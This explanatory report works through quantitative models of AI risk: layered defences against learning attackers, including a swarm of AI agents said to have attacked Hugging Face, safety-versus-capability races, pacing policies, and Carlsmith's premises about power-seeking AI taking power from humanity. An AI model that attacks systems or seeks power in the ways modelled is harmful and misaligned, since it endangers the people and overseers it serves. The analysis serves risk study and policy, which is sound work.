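With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the learner fails about 13 times before a breach, while independent attackers need about 4,600 attacks on average. With twenty layers, the learner fails about 27 times, while independent attackers need about 21 million attacks. Each new layer adds a little to the learner's work instead of multiplying it, so if the number of attempts doubles every year, the number of layers has to double too.

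Detection can restore the defender's advantage. Suppose the defender sometimes notices an attempt, then removes the attacker and repairs every broken layer. The attacker must then break all the layers without being noticed. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 separate attackers and 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If the defender notices 5% of attempts, the chance that anyone gets through is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers cuts that chance to about 2 in 100 million.

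That result is sensitive to the detection rate, though. If the defender notices 4% of attempts instead of 5%, the same formula gives a 59% chance of a breach.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell each other what they have learned, because defenders might be listening. That is plausible for rival criminals, but less so for a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, whose members communicated on a message board.

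The layers must also fail independently. If one attack in 10,000 uses a trick that defeats every layer at once, 10,000 attacks have a 63% chance of causing a breach, however many layers there are. Such a trick could easily exist if several layers rely on the same AI model.

### Detecting attacks or removing their target

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this kind of shared weakness in finance, where many firms may run AI agents on the same underlying model. Adding more such agents doesn't dilute the risk, because one fault can affect them all. The two researchers, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, then let the attacker's and the defender's capabilities both grow. They find that three kinds of protection age very differently:

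- **Removal** takes away the function that an attack would exploit, such as an agent's power to make irreversible payments. It works against attackers of any future capability.
- **Partial barriers** make the function harder to exploit. The defender has to keep rebuilding them at the attacker's growth rate.
- **Detection** has to beat the attacker's current level of capability, so its value fades as the attacker improves.

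Suppose, using invented costs, that the attacker's capability doubles every year, and that detection costs $1 million in the first year and rises in proportion to that capability. Five years of detection then cost $31 million, while barriers at $1 million per doubling cost $5 million. If capability doubles every four months instead, barriers cost $15 million and detection costs almost $4.7 billion. Removing the function costs the same in both cases, but the firm loses whatever useful work it did.

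Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that detection cannot work at all against irreversible harm, because they assume a review can't stop the harmful action before it takes effect. That assumption doesn't apply to a bank that holds large payments until someone has checked them, or to Lohn's intruder, who needs hundreds of attempts before doing any damage. Detection is useful in cases like these, where there is time to act on it.

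Their thresholds depend on the growth rate of offensive capability, which they don't estimate. All their numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting the model to real data the central open problem.

### Safety research against capability research

Gan applies the same kind of race to loss of control over AI, with safety research as the protection. Three papers from late 2026 share a model based on the 18-month scenario introduced earlier. Computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed a company uses 50% of it to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Better models speed up the research, so AI covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months.

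The hazard rate is:

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. At full speed, the hazard per unit of capability rises exponentially with capability and ends nine times as high as it started.

At full speed, safety knowledge grows by a constant 0.086 a month. Because safety knowledge appears in an exponent, protection grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. Over the 18 months, protection grows 4.7-fold, far too little to offset the hazard, which would grow about 1,200-fold without it.

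### Where the scenario's numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Gan, the document offers four options for doing this within one country:

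- A temporary pause on improving the most advanced AI, with all computing power serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- A delay, for example nine months, before companies can use a new model for their own AI research.
- A cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

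Three judgements from the worked example set the model's free parameters. The 18-month period sets the speed of research, and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed (a cumulative hazard of 1.386) sets the size of the danger. The productivity of safety research comes from the third judgement, that a "safety-case regime", in which the government enforces a cap like the one above, would reduce the chance to about 40% (a cumulative hazard of 0.511).

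To use the 40%, Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues but computing power doesn't grow. Waiting adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, so the new knowledge has to reduce the rest from 1.386 to 0.493:

1.386 × e^(−12d) = 0.493, which gives d = 0.086 a month

The growth rate of protection comes from two judgements about risk and Gan's assumption about how to represent the regime, and nobody has measured it. If the regime's risk were 50% instead of 40%, d would be 0.060, and protection would double every 11.5 months instead of 8.

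### Capping the risk without losing the lead

A government that slows its own companies also wants them to stay ahead of foreign rivals. AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator can guarantee that the hazard stays within a cap and the delay within 12 months. The cap is 4.9% a month in total, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

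Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model alone would be 57 times the cap. Getting below the cap means halving that hazard 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the regulator needs 17.2 of the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay). If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the scenario, the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

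One policy keeps both if safety research is at least 69% as productive. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then develops AI along its original path, a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs one eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

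Slowing AI development can increase the chance of catastrophe if safety research is unproductive. If the research produces no knowledge, minimum shares of computing power raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. If it is a quarter as productive as assumed, the cap delays AI by 52 months and raises the chance by about 20 points, assuming the full-speed risk is still 75%. The monthly risk is lower, but the added months make the total risk higher.

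A pause right at the start is an exception. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because the first model isn't very dangerous and the extra computing power gets the company past the later, more dangerous models faster. This assumes that the risk from each gain in capability doesn't depend on how quickly the gain comes.

### Races between companies and countries

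Competition can stop a company from choosing the safer pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each want to arrive first but count only their own share of the danger they create. In the model, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4%.

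The 18 months is an input, since Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing companies choose the assumed 50% share for capability research. The new result is how much the companies would slow down if they acted together. Spending more on safety achieves much less than slowing down together. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54% if they kept racing. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

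Growth in computing power can make an agreement between countries harder to enforce. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. At the start of the pause, a country that was six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years, with 16 times the computing power, it would need less than six months. This leaves less warning, so the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating.

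In the example, cooperation is worthwhile only while that catch-up time is longer than 6.9 months, which is the case until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. These dates depend on what Gan assumes each country gains and loses.

The AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo acknowledges that if the deal collapsed, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He wants them to agree that data centres built after the deal will be destroyed if it fails. Even if countries adopt Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

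### Replacing 75% with 25%

Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any company's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. Many forecasters would consider 75% far too high. In 2022, for example, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

Gan reruns the first model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed and lowers the risk under the safety-case regime from 40% to 10%, so that the regime still cuts the cumulative hazard by the same proportion. The productivity thresholds for safety research don't change. No policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 57%, and the policy that starts with a year of safety research still works if it is at least 69%. By the same scaling, that policy would leave a catastrophe risk of about 1.7% instead of 8%.

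The two thresholds stay the same because Gan also lowers the cap from 4.9% to 1.0% a month, which keeps the final model's hazard at 57 times the cap. If the regulator kept the original cap, the first threshold would fall from 57% to about 35% under the same formula. So a regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable risk does need to know whether the full-speed risk is 75% or 25%.

The explanation for the race changes more. If the full-speed risk is 75%, removing the contest to be first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If it is 25%, removing the contest closes 69%. Both figures come from removing the contest before making companies count the full danger they create. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed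 race, because companies would want to spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest.

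## What sensitivity analysis does and what it has found

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or form to see how much its conclusion changes. Gan did this by rerunning a model with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. A forecaster can change one input at a time, substitute another group's inputs, draw all the inputs at random thousands of times, look for the value at which a conclusion flips, or rebuild the model in a different form. These methods can show which assumptions a forecast depends on, but they can't show that the forecast is right.

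### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method changes one input and holds the others fixed. In the five-year example, a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every 12 months gives a 4% chance of catastrophe. Shortening the doubling time to 7 months raises that chance to 27%. Making the starting hazard ten times larger instead raises it to 36%. Adding both increases to the original 4% would give about 59%, but making both changes at once gives 96%.

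The method misses this because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. If the hazard already doubled every 4 months, a tenfold larger starting hazard would barely raise the risk, which would already be close to 100%. The comparison between inputs also depends on how far the forecaster moves each one. A tenfold change in the starting hazard and a less than twofold change in the doubling time are comparable only if each change reflects how unsure we are about that input.

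Changing one input at a time is still a quick way to find an input that hardly affects the result, as a critic of the AI 2027 model did with the starting time horizon.

### Swapping in another group's inputs

Forecasters who disagree can run the same model with each other's numbers. Hadshar did this with Epoch's Direct Approach, a May 2023 model that estimates how much computation transformative AI would need and when somebody could afford it. The replacement inputs came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

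| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Group's own probability by 2070 | Not given | 3.75% | 16% |

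Growth in spending moved the date most, closely followed by progress in algorithms. Epoch's range implies that spending doubles every 1.1 to 2.4 years, while the superforecasters' range implies 7 to 11 years. The superforecasters also put current spending at $35 million instead of $60 million, but that is less than one doubling.

A swap is useful because it tests a disagreement that real people have, but the model's output with their inputs can be very different from what they believe. Even with the superforecasters' growth rates, the model gave a probability for 2070 about 14 times their own. Most of their disagreement with Epoch's result must therefore come from the model's form, its other inputs or a different idea of the event. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.

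The inputs weren't perfectly matched either. The tournament asked about the efficiency of training image classifiers, while Epoch's input covered language and vision algorithms. Forecasters also stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, before Epoch had published the research behind its inputs. Some thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

### Which input carries the uncertainty

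A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one in Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models, repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from a range and produces a spread of outcomes. Touzet and colleagues recommend the method where data are scarce because experts can supply the ranges, but those ranges are still judgements, regardless of the number of draws.

The forecaster can then calculate how much of the spread would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of one input:

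share = 1 − (average variance of the outcome once the input is known) / (variance of the outcome now)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though computing power and human staff stay fixed. The model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

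An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

efficiency return = efficiency growth / research input growth

capability return = k × s × time horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × research input growth)

Research input growth is the growth in staff at leading AI companies. The number k describes how quickly the amount of research work falls off as tasks get longer, s is the share of time horizon growth that comes from better software, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

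With central values, the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and the capability return is 3.45. Across 200,000 draws, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli says that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the data are noisy and historical. The shares are more informative:

| Input | Range | Share of the uncertainty |
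|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Research input growth per year | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| k | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| σ | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| s | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Time horizon growth per year | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

The time horizon grows about twice as fast as efficiency, yet contributes nothing measurable to the uncertainty. One reason is that its doubling time ranges only from 107 to 161 days, a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 4.8 for efficiency. The horizon also affects only the capability return, which is above 1 in 85% of the draws. With the other inputs at their central values, that return would fall below 1 only if the horizon took more than about 15 months to double, well beyond the 161-day maximum.

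A share of 0.00 means that the remaining uncertainty about the growth rate, as the simulation represents it, hardly affects the outcome. Horizon growth itself still matters, because if the horizon stopped growing, the capability return would be zero and there could be no explosion.

The table also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Learning efficiency alone would remove 45% of the total, and learning the other five inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency combines with the other inputs. The capability return has a similar interaction. Lowering either k to the bottom of its range or σ to zero reduces the return to about 1.4, but doing both reduces it to 0.5. Changing one input at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the capability condition was safe.

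These shares apply to an intelligence explosion, which might do no harm. A devastating computer worm could also occur without one. The same growth rate could matter far more in a forecast of harm.

In the five-year hazard example, suppose doubling times of 4, 7 and 12 months are equally likely, as are starting hazards of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% a year. The doubling time then accounts for 63% of the variance in the calculated probability of catastrophe, the starting hazard for 25%, and the interaction between them for the other 12%. The doubling time's share would be smaller if its range were narrower.

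### A six-step argument with uncertain steps

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk from misaligned AI has no growth rate in it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the probabilities of six premises about the period to 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power (65%).
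2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Building versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

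Carlsmith's initial estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. In the initial estimate, the probabilities of the first three premises multiply to 21%, so those of the last three must multiply to about 24%.

Growth in AI capability enters mainly through the first premise. If such AI were certain to arrive by 2070, the 5% estimate would rise to only 7.7%, assuming the other probabilities stayed the same. They might change, since faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe. Still, the arrival date matters much less in this model than in a five-year hazard forecast.

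Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Adding more premises also tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. Some catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true, so the product of the six probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

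In 2022 a health economist entered the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in a forecasting contest. It adapts the six steps to a slightly different question, the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI if human-level AI is ever invented. The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run drew one person's answer at random for each step separately and multiplied the answers together.

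Multiplying the survey's averages gave 18.7%, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6%. About half the simulated results were below 3%. A single very low answer makes the product low, and high answers for other steps can't make up for it because no probability can exceed 100%.

The results are skewed, but 1.6% is the wrong summary of them because it is a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The geometric mean and the median are both 9%, but the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25%. This equals the product of the two steps' average probabilities, 50% times 50%, so the uncertainty about each step hasn't lowered the risk.

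The essay's own results are enough to rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. In about 5% of its simulations the risk was at least 50%, and those cases alone contribute 2.5 percentage points. The ordinary average of all the simulations was about 9.7%. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers gives nearly the same number. (The 18.7% is higher because the author had also used geometric means, of the odds, to average the answers to each step.)

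The author borrowed the method from a paper on why we see no alien civilisations. It works well there because a wide spread with many very low results bears directly on the chance that no such civilisations exist. But an estimate of the probability of catastrophe has to include the high results at full weight.

The better argument is that the spread matters for decisions. A homeowner who learns that a house has either a 1% or a 50% yearly risk of fire, depending on who did the wiring, should find out who did it, and knowing the average risk won't help much with that. However, we can't tell from the survey whether its spread reflects different possible worlds or just disagreement among respondents.

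### Changing the form of the model

A 2023 interactive version of Carlsmith's argument lets users enter their own values for its six probabilities, compare them with those of expert reviewers and add uncertainty to each. As more uncertainty is added, the median estimate falls from the original 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changes.

The people who built it also point out that the effect reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several things to happen. Uncertainty about each of them then lowers the median chance of survival. If the two steps in the example are safeguards that must both hold, the median chance of catastrophe is 91%, though the average is 75%. A forecaster who reports medians can therefore make AI look safer or more dangerous just by choosing how to phrase the steps.

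The health economist's next essay kept the survey answers but replaced the six-step chain, which ignores the order of events. In the new model, the outcome depends on which comes first: out-of-control AI, a solution to making AI safe, or an unrelated disaster. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, although part of the decrease shifted to other disasters.

In the survey, the median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving the safety problem was 2060. A model that used only those medians would always have the solution arriving a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come first, and the race model included their answers. The essay added no new information about AI, so the one-third reduction comes entirely from a choice that most readers of the first model wouldn't have noticed.

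Newer work has also changed the form of the models. Models of the returns to AI research had usually treated research effort as a single quantity, and Tadepalli split it into capability and efficiency. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of the draws, and both conditions hold in 49%. Touzet and colleagues want models with several causal steps, such as the cyberattack models, to include how each step affects the others, for example with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events change the probability of other events.

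Changing a model's form can reveal assumptions that changing its inputs would not. When Kokotajlo switched from superexponential to exponential growth, for example, his forecast date moved by five years. But nobody can list every possible form, so three models may agree only because they all leave out the same thing.

### How these analyses go wrong

The most common failure is to use input ranges that are too narrow. The superforecasters' 90% range for growth in AI spending ended at 11% a year, and Epoch's 80% range began at 34%, so either at least one range was badly overconfident or the two measured different things. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth is wide, but published estimates vary even more, by about a factor of ten. A narrow range also makes an input look unimportant, because the analysis doesn't vary it enough to cause much variance in the forecast.

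Treating correlated inputs as independent can change the estimated risk. In the example with two steps, each at 10% or 90%, the average risk was 25%. If the steps are always both high or both low, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises to 41%. The simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* mixed answers from different people, which removes any correlation between one person's answers. Those answers may have been correlated, since ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, and half of those ten gave two or more.

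Repeated attacks raise the same problem, because attackers learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues point out that a model of phishing that ignores this learning underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

Many simulations vary the growth rate but keep the same growth law, so their spread of results looks like a full account of the uncertainty even though it leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The three growth laws compared earlier gave two-year risks from 1.4% to almost 100%. Varying the exponential doubling time within limits consistent with the past growth they share would not have produced that full range.

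The last failure is to report a number without the event it refers to. Carlsmith's 5% and the 1.6% in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* refer to different events, so reading the difference as a fall of two thirds is misleading. The 5% is for a catastrophe by 2070 and includes the chance that nobody builds the necessary AI by then, while the 1.6% has no deadline and assumes that somebody builds it. Comparing either figure with the 49% for an intelligence explosion would be even more misleading.

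### The doubling time at which the risk passes 10%

A forecaster finds a break-even value by fixing the conclusion and working backwards to the input that would produce it. People who can't agree on a probability distribution for the growth rate may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even value. The method doesn't show how likely the rate is to fall on either side, and the value holds only if the other inputs stay fixed.

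Suppose a government would act if the five-year risk of catastrophe were above 10%, and the hazard again starts at 0.1% a year. A 10% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, so the growth rate g has to satisfy:

0.001 × (e^(5g) − 1)/g = 0.105

No simple formula gives g, but trial and error works. From the earlier results, the answer lies between 7 and 12 months. Ten months gives 7.3% and 9 months gives 10.3%. The break-even doubling time is about 9.1 months. It moves a lot when the rest of the question changes:

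| Change to the example | Break-even doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 months |
| The starting hazard is 0.01% a year | 5.7 months |
| The starting hazard is 1% a year | 31 months |
| The period is ten years | 23 months |
| The government acts at 50% | 6.1 months |

If the hazard starts above 2.1% a year, the five-year risk passes 10% with no growth at all.

The 9.1 months applies to the hazard, not to capability. Under the power rule, the risk passes 10% when the exponent a reaches 0.32 for METR's 89-day doubling time, 0.47 for 131 days and 0.71 for 196 days. All three trends therefore put the risk above 10% if a is 1, as in the simplest forecasts, and none does if a is 0.2, roughly what the growth in reported cybercrime losses suggested. The choice between the trends affects the government's decision only if a lies between 0.32 and 0.71.

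Protection also changes the threshold. If the danger doubles every 4 months, protection that doubles every 7 months is just enough to keep the risk below 10%.

All of these values assume that the hazard keeps growing exponentially for the whole five years. If it never exceeds 2% a year, the five-year risk can't reach 10% however short the doubling time, because five years at 2% give a risk of only 9.5%.
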